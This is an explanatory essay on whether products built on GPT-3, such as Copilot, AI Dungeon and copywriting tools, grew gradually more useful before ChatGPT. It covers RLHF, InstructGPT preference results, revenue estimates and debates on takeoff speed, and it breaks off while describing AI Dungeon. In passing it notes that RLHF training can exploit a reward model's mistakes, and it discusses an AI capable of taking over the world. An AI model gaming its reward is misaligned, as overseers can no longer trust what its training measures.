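# Did GPT-3-era products such as GitHub Copilot and AI Dungeon show a gradual rise in usefulness before ChatGPT?

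## The models and products between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a large language model that generates text, in May 2020 and released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ChatGPT signed up a million users in five days, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models. In the two and a half years between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, other companies built products on GPT-3 and its descendants, including text games, tools for drafting advertisements, an assistant that completed programmers' code and software that answered customers' questions.

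Those products matter to a dispute about whether language models suddenly became broadly useful when OpenAI trained one to hold a conversation, or whether the products were already getting more useful each year and ChatGPT was when the public noticed. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of how the models worked, because the early ones did not respond to requests the way ChatGPT does.

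### How a base model completes text

The original GPT-3 is a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wᵢ₋₁, the model assigns a probability P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) to every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page. The user's text is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the completion. Outside developers used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, a paid interface that let their software send prompts to the model. OpenAI (2020) described the API at launch as "text in, text out."

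That procedure does not treat a prompt as a request. The Decoder, an AI news site, published GPT-3's completion of the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences." The completion was four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who headed OpenAI's work on making models do what people intend, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." A web page that opens with one such request may well be a list of similar requests.

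Developers got around this by writing prompts whose most likely continuation was the text they wanted. OpenAI called this "programming" the model with a few examples. To have a sentence corrected, for instance, a developer would type a faulty sentence labeled "Original," its correction labeled "Standard American English," the sentence that needed fixing, and the second label again, after which the model would write the correction. Sometimes a prompt set a scene instead of giving examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) gives illustrative prompts in the style that customers used. One for GPT-3 begins with a parent whose second grader has asked what a passage means, then gives the passage, and ends with "I rephrased it for him in plain terms that a second grader could understand:". The matching prompt for an instruction-tuned model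 is "Summarize this for a second-grade student," followed by the passage.

### Training a model to follow instructions

The shorter prompt worked because of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. From the start, the API let customers fine-tune models on their own data. This kind of tuning makes a model better at one job, such as handling a single firm's support messages. Instruction tuning aims to teach a model to do whatever a written request asks, instead of merely continuing the text.

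Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train their instruction-tuned models, called InstructGPT, in three stages. First, the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the fine-tuned GPT-3 on another 31,000 prompts to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Training a model against a reward model based on human rankings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

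The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a numerical score, r(x, y). It is trained so that σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), approximates the probability that a contractor prefers y₁ to y₂. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1.1 points means that the contractor picks the higher-scoring answer about three times in four. In the last stage, the language model is trained to increase r(x, y) minus a penalty that grows as the model differs more from the version trained only to imitate the contractors. Without a penalty, training can raise the score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

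Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers 85 percent of the time over those of the same-sized GPT-3. The figure fell to 71 percent when each GPT-3 request began with a helpful opening text containing worked examples. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best opening text, so the prompting was fairly expert. Good prompting could recover some, but far from all, of what instruction tuning added.

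OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) offered the explanation that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that tuning used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data that went into the original training, which leaves little room to teach anything new. If that is right, the difference between 2020 and 2022 was partly in how easily ordinary people could use the model's existing abilities.

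OpenAI trained the instruction-tuned models sold in its API on the same human feedback as those in the research paper, but by what it called a "slightly different" method. For text-davinci-002, the main text model of 2022, the news site VentureBeat, quoting the data-labeling company Scale, described that method as fine-tuning on human-written answers and on highly scored model outputs. Its successor, text-davinci-003, came out in the last days of November 2022 and did use RLHF. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reported Leike's statement that the new model scored higher on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable," and compared the two models' answers to one prompt. The prompt asked which frameworks could run the server side of a web application, and for the pros and cons of each. The answer from text-davinci-002 named three frameworks, mentioned that each had pros and cons without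 listing them, and advised the user to choose carefully. The answer from text-davinci-003 was a numbered list that included the pros and cons.

ChatGPT, which followed within days, had chat tuning, which is instruction tuning on dialogues of several turns, usually with RLHF on top. According to OpenAI (2022), human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with machine-written suggestions to help them. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data, recast as dialogue. It then took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked messages at random, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank the results to train a new reward model. The starting point was a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series, which also includes text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. That model had finished its original training early in 2022, most of a year before ChatGPT's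 release.

### What companies built

A product on the API essentially assembled a prompt, sent it to the model and used the completion. By March 2021 more than 300 applications worked this way, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

Games and interactive stories suited a base model best, because its training prepared it to continue a story. In *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure, the player types an action and the model writes what happens next. Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write dialogue for Lucy, the heroine of a virtual-reality film, so she could talk with visitors. Copywriting tools turned a product description into an advertisement or a blog post, and VentureBeat listed marketing material among the established uses of language models by early 2022.

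GitHub, the site where many of the world's software developers store and share their code, introduced Copilot as an assistant that reads the code around the cursor and proposes whole lines or functions (GitHub, 2021). Copilot ran on Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on billions of lines of public source code as well as ordinary text. According to OpenAI (2021), Codex could take in 14 kilobytes of Python code at once, compared with 4 for GPT-3. Because half-written code is already a good prompt, programmers could get useful completions without phrasing a request.

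In products for customer support, search and feedback analysis, the software first found or gathered the relevant text, and the model then worked on it. OpenAI sold a ready-made tool for support bots that searched a company's documents, pasted the most relevant passages into the prompt, and had GPT-3 complete an answer from them, with no fine-tuning. Algolia, a search company, used GPT-3 to match readers' questions to the part of an article that answered them. In tests on 2.1 million news articles, Algolia reported precision of at least 91 percent, and correct answers to complex questions four times as often as with BERT, an older language model from Google. Viable used GPT-3 to turn surveys, help-desk tickets and reviews into a short summary of what was annoying a client's customers. OpenAI picked these cases to advertise its API and gave no user numbers for any of them, so they show what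 people were building but are weak evidence of how much it helped.

Some customers also used OpenAI's models for conversation. Ouyang and colleagues sorted the prompts that customers had sent to an early instruction-tuned model through the Playground, OpenAI's test page for the API. Requests to generate text made up 45.6 percent, open questions 12.4 percent, brainstorming 11.2 percent and chat 8.4 percent. A typical chat prompt was a script that described a helpful and friendly assistant, gave a line or two of dialogue, and stopped just after the assistant's name so that the model would supply the next line.

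### The releases in order

- May 2020: OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a date that OpenAI (2020) gave in its year-end update.
- June 11, 2020: OpenAI launched the API in a private beta, open to customers it had approved.
- January 2021: OpenAI put an early instruction-tuned model into the API, as a beta.
- June 29, 2021: GitHub released a preview of Copilot with a limited number of places.
- August 10, 2021: OpenAI offered Codex to outside developers, free, in a private beta.
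- November 18, 2021: OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for the API.
- January 27, 2022: OpenAI made instruction-tuned models the API's default.
- March 15, 2022: OpenAI released text-davinci-002 and its coding counterpart, which could insert text in the middle of a document as well as at the end (the date comes from a user's forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*).
- June 21, 2022: GitHub put Copilot on general sale at $10 a month or $100 a year.
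- November 28, 2022: Leike posted about the newly released text-davinci-003, as The Decoder reported.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview."

Instruction tuning appears on this list almost two years before ChatGPT. The changes in late November 2022 were narrower: RLHF in a commercially available model, training on dialogue, and a free website where anyone could chat with a model. They arrived within days of one another, so it is hard to attribute what followed to any one of them.

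### The question and its three measures

Whether ChatGPT was a sudden jump in usefulness depends on the trend in earlier products from June 2020 to November 2022, because a sudden jump is a rise much larger than that trend would have produced in the same time. If these products were already becoming more useful, ChatGPT continued a trend, but if their usefulness was flat, something that OpenAI added in late 2022 made the difference, and chat tuning is the leading candidate. Steady growth can also look flat at first. A product that doubles its users every six months will show little growth in its early years on a chart with a linear scale.

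The answer also depends on how usefulness is measured. The number of users is the simplest measure, but it depends heavily on price and access. GitHub counted more than 1.2 million developers in the Copilot preview before it charged any of them, and an API with a waiting list can gain users only as fast as its owner admits them.

Subscription revenue is a stricter test of usefulness, since subscribers have to decide every month that the product is worth the money. Companies usually report it as annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income scaled up to a full year. But revenue can lag far behind use. ChatGPT had a million users in its first week, before it had a paid plan.

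Controlled comparisons come closest to measuring usefulness in the everyday sense. Researchers have some people do a task with the tool and others without it, then compare the time taken or the quality of the work. Each study covers one task and one group of people, often under artificial conditions. These studies are also irrelevant to games, which can have many devoted, paying players without improving anyone's work.

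The three measures can therefore give different results for the same product, and people's impressions can differ from all of them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told *Forbes* in early 2023 that the staff had not been very impressed with ChatGPT before its release. "None of us were like, 'This is really useful,'" he said, as quoted by Willison. The number of sign-ups in the first five days suggests that many people outside the company disagreed, or were at least curious. Brockman's colleagues had worked with the underlying models for months and knew how to prompt them, which may be why a friendlier interface did not seem like much of an advance to them. The 85 percent preference for InstructGPT needs similar caution, because it falls under none of the three measures. The contractors judged answers to requests that other people had written, and nobody checked whether those people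 got more done.

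## The case that chat tuning caused a jump

The clearest statement of this view came from a dispute over whether AI safety researchers had done harm. Critics had complained that RLHF made models more useful and profitable, and so sped up the arrival of dangerous ones. In January 2023 Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now," because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well.

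Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, the forum that hosted the discussion, found this very confusing so soon after ChatGPT, "where approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF." If he was right, RLHF was the main reason for ChatGPT's success.

### Habryka's argument by elimination

ChatGPT was by far the most successful AI product up to that point. Habryka thought the passage of time could not explain its success, because no one had produced a comparable product in the year and a half since GPT-3. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his point. He also thought other companies had not been about to do the same thing, since no other lab focused on AI capabilities had built its own system for RLHF. The one exception was Anthropic, which he set aside because many of its staff had worked at OpenAI.

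Christiano asked how much credit should go to other things, including Jasper, a copywriting tool built on OpenAI's models. Habryka thought Jasper had made little difference, because it had far fewer users than ChatGPT and had caused much less excitement. He also guessed that the move from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected total investment in AI more than the move from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, and that both had affected it much more than the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5. His guess implies two jumps, with little change between them while companies were building the early products.

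He also guessed that ChatGPT would do as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, largely by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that at least half of its impact came from RLHF. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, he raised his estimate of the impact by half. These figures are guesses about where money would go. Investors react to publicity and to what they expect from later models, so even an accurate figure would be weak evidence of how much ChatGPT helped its users.

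This argument is weakest where it assumes that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed the underlying model, starting ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model, and put the result on a free website. Comparing GPT-3 in 2020 with ChatGPT in 2022 therefore cannot separate the effects of these changes.

The two men also disagreed about which part of the tuning mattered. Christiano thought that training the model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka considered this the likely crux. He argued that RLHF can train a model toward a wider range of goals and that good examples for imitation would have been much harder to produce. He also argued that imitation gives a company less control over whether its chatbot says something controversial, which he called the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic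 Bing chatbot, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. This is a better argument than the one from elimination, because a company can release a chatbot to millions of people only if its worst answers are rare. A technique that barely improved the average answer might therefore still determine whether the company had a product it could release.

In the comments under Christiano's post, another participant described trying text-davinci-002 on dialogue, including several small Turing tests, with unimpressive results. The same person tried ChatGPT on its release day and quickly found it qualitatively better at conversation, but said poor prompting might explain the earlier results. A developer who had worked with OpenAI's API models most days for about a year saw the big improvement earlier, between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, which came out at least eight months before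 ChatGPT.

### Usefulness can jump while ability climbs smoothly

Models can suddenly become more useful without a sudden jump in what they can do. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the future of AI, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) divides progress into three parts. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow roughly threefold a year. The third part, which he calls "unhobbling," is fixing obvious things that hold models back by default, and he says it leads to "step-changes in usefulness."

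Aschenbrenner gives the example of a person who has to answer a hard math problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The person may know enough to solve it but will still fail, and does much better with scratch paper. In his account, a base model has the knowledge to answer a question but uses it to guess how a random piece of internet text would continue. RLHF gets the model to apply that knowledge to the question. Aschenbrenner called this "the magic of ChatGPT" and wrote that good RLHF "made models usable and useful to real people for the first time."

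Ouyang and colleagues published examples that fit this account. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story requests, while InstructGPT began the story. When asked the purpose of a variable in a short program, GPT-3 listed four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave a nearly correct explanation. French and code made up a tiny share of the tuning data, so the tuning can hardly have taught InstructGPT either one. However, the researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, and they noted that GPT-3 answers the programming question about half the time.

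OpenAI's argument that tuning took little computing also supports the case for a jump. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is the work a machine doing a quadrillion operations a second completes in a day. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took 60 petaflop/s-days, and the imitation stage took 4.9.

As evidence that tuning helps models complete tasks, Aschenbrenner cited tests of GPT-4, a later model, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The tasks required a model to carry out several steps by itself. The base model scored 5 percent, the tuned model that OpenAI released scored 20 percent, and better tuning combined with software tools raised the score to nearly 40 percent. This is a cleaner comparison than GPT-3 against ChatGPT because the underlying model was the same throughout. The results show that tuning can multiply what a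 model gets done, but not that it did so for GPT-3, a much weaker model.

### The preference experiment

For the GPT-3 era, Aschenbrenner relied on a comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, RLHF did more to make a model helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

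The researchers designed the test fairly carefully, using prompts from API customers whose data they had kept out of training. Most comparisons used prompts written for an early instruction-tuned model, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. They also hired a second group of contractors who had produced no training data, in case the first group preferred answers in the style it had taught the model. The second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

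Evaluators preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time (±3 points), and 71 percent of the time (±4 points) when GPT-3 had expert prompting. Under the formula behind the reward model, these win rates correspond to leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 on the model's scale, so expert prompting closed roughly half the gap. Win rates do not combine this neatly in practice, but the estimate suggests that a skilled developer could already get about half the benefit from GPT-3 in 2020.

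RLHF also improved on imitation alone. In 73.4 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT to a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written answers. This counts against the claim by Christiano, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, that imitation works nearly as well. However, the imitation model learned from only thousands of human-written answers, and more or better ones might have narrowed the difference.

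Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language tasks with written instructions. The resulting models did about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to them 78 and 79 percent of the time. The public collections consisted mostly of tasks that a computer can grade easily, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. Instruction tuning gained little when the training tasks differed this much from what customers wanted. In 2021 OpenAI had an unusually good supply of customer requests to train on, which helps explain why nobody else had arrived at ChatGPT by an easier route.

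Contractors' preferences only partly reflect a model's ability. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of a GPT-3 model 100 times larger, even though the smaller model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They must therefore have preferred it partly because its answers addressed the request and were laid out sensibly. InstructGPT models also improved in substance. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, such as summarizing, they made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3, with the different sizes of each model pooled. For a company showing the output to its customers, halving that rate could matter more than any improvement in style.

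### Altman's memory of selling GPT-3

In an on-stage interview transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company released GPT-3 through an API because it could not work out what product to build and hoped that someone else would. He said some startup founders were excited, but most of the world paid no attention. The only real businesses he could remember on the GPT-3 API were a few that sold copywriting, which he called "kind of the only thing GPT3 was over the economic threshold on."

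However, OpenAI noticed that people loved talking to the model in the Playground, even though GPT-3 "was terrible at chat." Altman explained that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to use RLHF to make it easy to talk to. By his account, this habit eventually led the company to build ChatGPT. Tuning produced a model that could meet the existing demand for conversation.

Chat made up only 8.4 percent of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted, which seems to contradict him, but customers may have chatted a good deal more than that figure suggests. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt. A conversation on the Playground meant resubmitting the whole script with each new line, so this step would probably have removed most of the turns in any long chat.

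Altman was speaking from memory five years later, as the head of the company that sells ChatGPT. He recalled that by the time of GPT-3.5, people could build about eight kinds of business on the API instead of one, but he gave no dates and did not list the eight. If the number is roughly right, the range of uses was widening while ChatGPT was still in development, which does not help the case for a jump. Tuning might still explain the increase, because OpenAI was adding instruction-tuned models to the API during the same years, but then the rise began before OpenAI released a model trained specifically to chat.

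### A strong version and a weak version

The claim that tuning made models useful has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, base models had little practical value even to skilled users, and tuning created their usefulness. In the weak version, base models were already valuable to people who knew how to use them, and tuning made that value available to everyone else.

None of the three men holds the strong version without reservation. Aschenbrenner qualifies his phrase "useful to real people for the first time" earlier in the same essay, where he says GPT-3 was commercially useful "in a few narrow ways," such as simple marketing copy. His idea of unhobbling also depends on the ability having been there already. Altman makes an exception for copywriting. Habryka had long argued that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial use, which is consistent with either version.

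An example from a 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, illustrates the weak version by comparing two much later models. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was," a base model wrote George W. Bush's name and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. A tuned model gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both answers named Bush, but anyone could have used the second as written, while a program using the first would have needed a rule for cutting it off.

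Both versions predict that the products of 2020 to 2022 would be narrow and would cluster where the job is already to continue a text, as in stories, advertisements and half-written code. They also predict a lot of work on prompts. Fortune (2022) reported in January of that year, when the API was OpenAI's only commercial product, that it could be very difficult to get GPT-3 to write what a user wanted. Customers had adapted so thoroughly that they rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, and Ouyang and colleagues had to pay contractors to write the first batch of instructions. Finally, both versions predict little growth in users or revenue until tuned models arrived.

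The strong and weak versions make different predictions about the people who did use the early products. If the strong version is true, a controlled trial of a tool built on an untuned model should find little or no benefit, even for experts, and any early product that did well should turn out to have used a tuned model. A single sound trial showing a large benefit would refute the strong version for that kind of work. Such a trial would be compatible with the weak version, which predicts real benefits for a small number of people and for customers of companies that hid the prompting behind a simple form or a code editor. But if the weak version is true, a better interface could do much of what tuning did, which makes it hard to credit tuning with all of ChatGPT's success.

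The date of the jump also helps test whether instruction tuning was enough to cause it. OpenAI offered instruction-tuned models in its API from January 2021 and made them the default a year later. If instruction tuning was enough, products on the API should have started growing faster around those dates. Their growth should have stayed slow until the end of November 2022 if the jump required training on dialogue.

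## The case that usefulness was already rising

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano told Habryka that he doubted RLHF explained ChatGPT's success. He had seen RLHF make only a modest difference in side-by-side comparisons of text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned by imitation, and text-davinci-003, which it had tuned with RLHF. This is a fairer test than comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT because both text-davinci models belong to the GPT-3.5 family, although OpenAI may have changed other things between them.

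Christiano thought ChatGPT did well because it was much easier to access than the API models and because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users, whereas the API models were for developers. He also thought the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was, so word spread quickly once large numbers of people tried one. If ChatGPT really was far more capable than its predecessors, he expected most of the improvement to have come from something other than RLHF. In his view, the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were much weaker than GPT-3.5.

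In this reply, Christiano conceded a good deal to the other side. He put training a model as a conversational assistant first on his list, and that is most of what chat tuning means. He denied only that the reinforcement learning part was essential. Another commenter suggested that Character.AI, a chatbot service that impressed people, might have managed without reinforcement learning by relying on prompting and on fine-tuning with role-play dialogue, but admitted that the company might have used RLHF as well.

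Christiano and Habryka came closer to agreeing on the size of the effect than on its cause. Christiano had called Habryka's $10 billion estimate unreasonable. After learning that Habryka was counting all AI investment, perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion a year, he said he could probably accept an increase of 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

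### How OpenAI's staff described it

People at OpenAI also played down the technical advance. In January 2023 Altman called the change from GPT-3 in the API to ChatGPT an "incremental update" that should have been predictable, Tech Monitor reported. He had expected about a tenth of the users and hype that it got. In the same interview he was trying to cool expectations for GPT-4, so he had some reason to make progress sound steady.

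In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), ChatGPT developer John Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed little difference in raw ability between ChatGPT and earlier models, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable." His colleague Liam Fedus said the team had made few changes since InstructGPT and did not want to oversell the result, but that the conversational data had turned out to have "a big positive impact." The benchmarks of the time evidently did not measure some of what mattered to users, and training on dialogue improved at least part of that.

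### Hundreds of millions of dollars

Christiano also listed language-model startups with billion-dollar valuations and applications "making hundreds of millions of dollars" among the influences on AI investment other than ChatGPT. If companies were earning that much before December 2022, it would be hard to argue that GPT-3-era products had been of little use. But he didn't name the companies or say when they earned the money, and he was writing two months after ChatGPT came out.

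Copilot is the easiest product to check. According to Futurum Group's *GitHub CoPilot Research*, GitHub counted a million developers using it in June 2023, a year after it went on sale. Even if a million subscribers had paid the full $10 a month from the first day, they would have paid about $53 million by the time ChatGPT appeared, and Copilot's annual recurring revenue would have been $120 million. For combined annual recurring revenue to reach even $200 million, other products would have needed at least $80 million between them. Most of that would have had to come from copywriting firms, which Altman recalled as the only real businesses on the GPT-3 API.

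A forecast from the GPT-3 period suggests revenue on a similar scale. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on AI and economic growth, cited a median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus that the GPT models would bring in $1 billion from customers over four to five years. That averages $200 million to $250 million a year, and since revenue would start near zero, it should be well below that average in the early years. Christiano's figure is therefore best read as a high estimate of the annual rate around the start of 2023, unless he was also counting older language software such as machine translation. Even a quarter of his figure would be fast growth for products that did not exist in mid-2020.

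### Why smaller effects should come first

Four years before ChatGPT, Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that he expected AI progress to be gradual. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. If the final version would transform the world, the slightly worse one should already have large effects. Christiano was writing about "takeoff," the period when AI becomes powerful enough to remake the economy, but the same reasoning applies to a chatbot.

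The mechanism is competition for profit. Christiano's example, debated in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is a company that can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. He argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train a lesser system that could still transform the world, because they would have earned enormous profits for six months. Investors looking for such opportunities would fund the lesser systems first, so usefulness would rise gradually.

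This argument depends on companies taking the opportunities available to them. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate, describes a company that designs brilliant products for years but has no sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from nearly zero to millions overnight. Christiano thinks AI firms rarely miss such easy gains, because they care about profit and are trying to make their models useful.

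OpenAI in 2022 looks uncomfortably like the company with no sales department. Altman told the same January interviewer that OpenAI had had the model for about ten months, and that he had believed people would want to use it through dialogue but expected someone else to build the product. *Forbes*, as quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on internally. None of the hundreds of companies building on the API found the most popular use. That counts against Christiano's theory, even though OpenAI's rules discouraged many chatbots and ten months is short for a theory about change over years.

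Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects sudden change, had predicted this in general terms. He argued that a precursor with 95 percent of a technology need not have even 10 percent of its impact. He pointed out that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Christiano usually answers that such jumps happen in neglected areas. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said computers improved suddenly at the board game Go because people had invested so little in it before. That explanation is reasonable, but it weakens the forecast by allowing a jump wherever investors have overlooked something.

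Yudkowsky's argument fits the user numbers better, since within two months ChatGPT had many times as many users as Copilot's preview drew in a year. But the older products had more revenue in 2022, because only they charged users.

### Judging the view by revenue

In 2023 Christiano proposed a way to score the wider debate. Both sides expect AI to eventually cause explosive growth, with world output doubling within a year, but they disagree about how much revenue AI will generate before then. On the gradual view, revenue first climbs to tens of trillions of dollars a year. On the sudden view, explosive growth could begin when revenue is at almost any lower level, and Christiano used a range from $10 million to $10 trillion.

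That range covers six factors of ten. If probability under the sudden view is spread evenly across them, revenue had a two-thirds chance of reaching $1 billion, his guess for 2023, because that figure is two factors of ten into the range. Under the gradual view, reaching it was nearly certain, so the evidence favors the gradual view by 3 to 2. At $100 billion, the ratio would be 3 to 1.

One critic objected that the sudden view makes no such prediction. Translation alone is reportedly a $60 billion industry, so anyone could have foreseen a billion dollars of AI revenue without expecting AI to transform anything. Christiano replied that it had not been obvious in advance that a model trained to imitate human text could handle customer support, write marketing copy or help software engineers. Those were the main commercial uses in the GPT-3 years, so he counted their existence as evidence,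 regardless of how much revenue they brought in.

The test provides little evidence about the years before ChatGPT. Revenue of $100 million a year would have passed one of the six factors of ten, for a ratio of only 6 to 5. The scale is also too coarse to show whether there was a jump in late 2022. A tenfold rise in a single year would feel like a break to everyone in the industry but would be only one step on Christiano's chart. His long-run view could therefore be right even if ChatGPT was a step change in usefulness.

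### What people said about Copilot in 2022

*Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines*, an essay from the first half of 2022, described a tool that was limited but improving for its users. The writer's impression was that people used Copilot every day and found it increasingly useful, although it rarely got the right line on the first try. The essay still called the tool "pretty rudimentary" and its productivity gains "currently marginal." The writer thought it mostly helped beginners in a programming language and was of little use for advanced machine-learning code. These were the impressions of an enthusiast in the AI community, formed when Copilot was still free.

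The writer expected small gains to compound. If Copilot completed 1 percent of lines correctly, its developers would work about 1 percent faster and build the next version slightly sooner. At that rate, doubling their speed would take 70 versions, so the argument works only if each version brings a larger gain than the last. A commenter pointed out that the next version must also cost less than 1.01 times as much to develop as the last, whereas software improvements usually get more expensive. The writer answered that a better tool attracts more users, which provides more training data.

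The essay also covered reasons progress might stall, drawing on a talk by Jared Kaplan, who studies how models improve with size. One was limited training data, since GitHub held about 50 billion tokens of distinct Python code, while GPT-3 was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens of text. Another was the difficulty of writing long programs. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets n tokens right with probability pⁿ. At 99 percent accuracy, a 20-token line comes out right about 82 percent of the time and a 200-token function about 13 percent. This calculation helps explain why Copilot was useful for finishing a line well before it could write a program. It could also explain why usefulness rose gradually, because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of code that a programmer can expect to be right.

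One commenter argued that a tool like Copilot should make people expect a slower takeoff. The theory of a sudden explosion assumes a critical threshold, below which AI does little to advance AI research. Copilot was well below human ability but already saved the commenter from typing some lines of code. Another reader replied that the threshold might still lie ahead. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a later explainer, described Codex as an early system that slightly speeds up AI research before others speed it up a lot.

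### What should show up before November 2022

If usefulness was already rising, revenue from early products should have grown through 2021 and 2022, and companies should have found uses beyond copywriting that customers would pay for. Controlled trials of the products should have found that people worked faster or better with them. Flat revenue, or the same few uses in late 2022 as in 2020, would be evidence against a rise.

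A trial showing that Copilot helped programmers in 2022 would not by itself show a rise in usefulness, because it would cover only one point in time. Researchers would also need similar trials of an earlier version, or at least some other record of how the product changed. Revenue has the advantage that companies track it continuously, but it also rises when a company hires more salespeople.

Model capabilities may also have risen gradually even if adoption did not. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of improvement is the same. In Christiano's account of ChatGPT, public beliefs similarly lagged behind the models' improvement. Models improved for two and a half years while most people had never tried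 one, and then millions tried one within days.

Christiano argued in his original post that holding back RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make the change more abrupt when they found out. He thought that without ChatGPT, the public would probably have caught on when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. In that case, the surge in users would have come a few months later and might have been just as sudden. People who had never used a language model went from no benefit to some on the day they signed up, however smoothly the models had been improving.

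## AI Dungeon and the copywriting tools

If language models were becoming more useful before ChatGPT, more people should have used and paid for text products each year. The game *AI Dungeon* and the copywriting tools Jasper and Copy.ai have enough public figures to check this. The game gained a large audience almost at once, and its audience then stayed roughly the same size. The copywriting tools went from nothing to about $82 million in annual recurring revenue in around two years.

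### What happens in a turn of AI Dungeon

Nick Walton, a student in Utah, wrote the first version of *AI Dungeon* at a hackathon in 2019. He wanted a computer to do the job of the dungeon master, the person who narrates a game of Dungeons & Dragons and decides what happens when players try something. The 2019 chapter of Aaron Reed's *50 Years of Text Games* reproduces part of a session. The player picks an input marked "Do" and types "search for another book," which the game adds to the story as "You search for another book." An input marked "Story" adds the player's words unchanged, so the player can narrate events as well as act in them.

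The software then builds a prompt from the recent story, the new line and any facts the player has pinned to stay in the prompt. Walton (2020) wrote on Twitter that the game sent GPT-3 only the last 1,000 or so tokens, or about 750 words. The model has no other record of the story, and the game keeps no map or inventory, so a sword lost 800 words ago can reappear in the player's hand.

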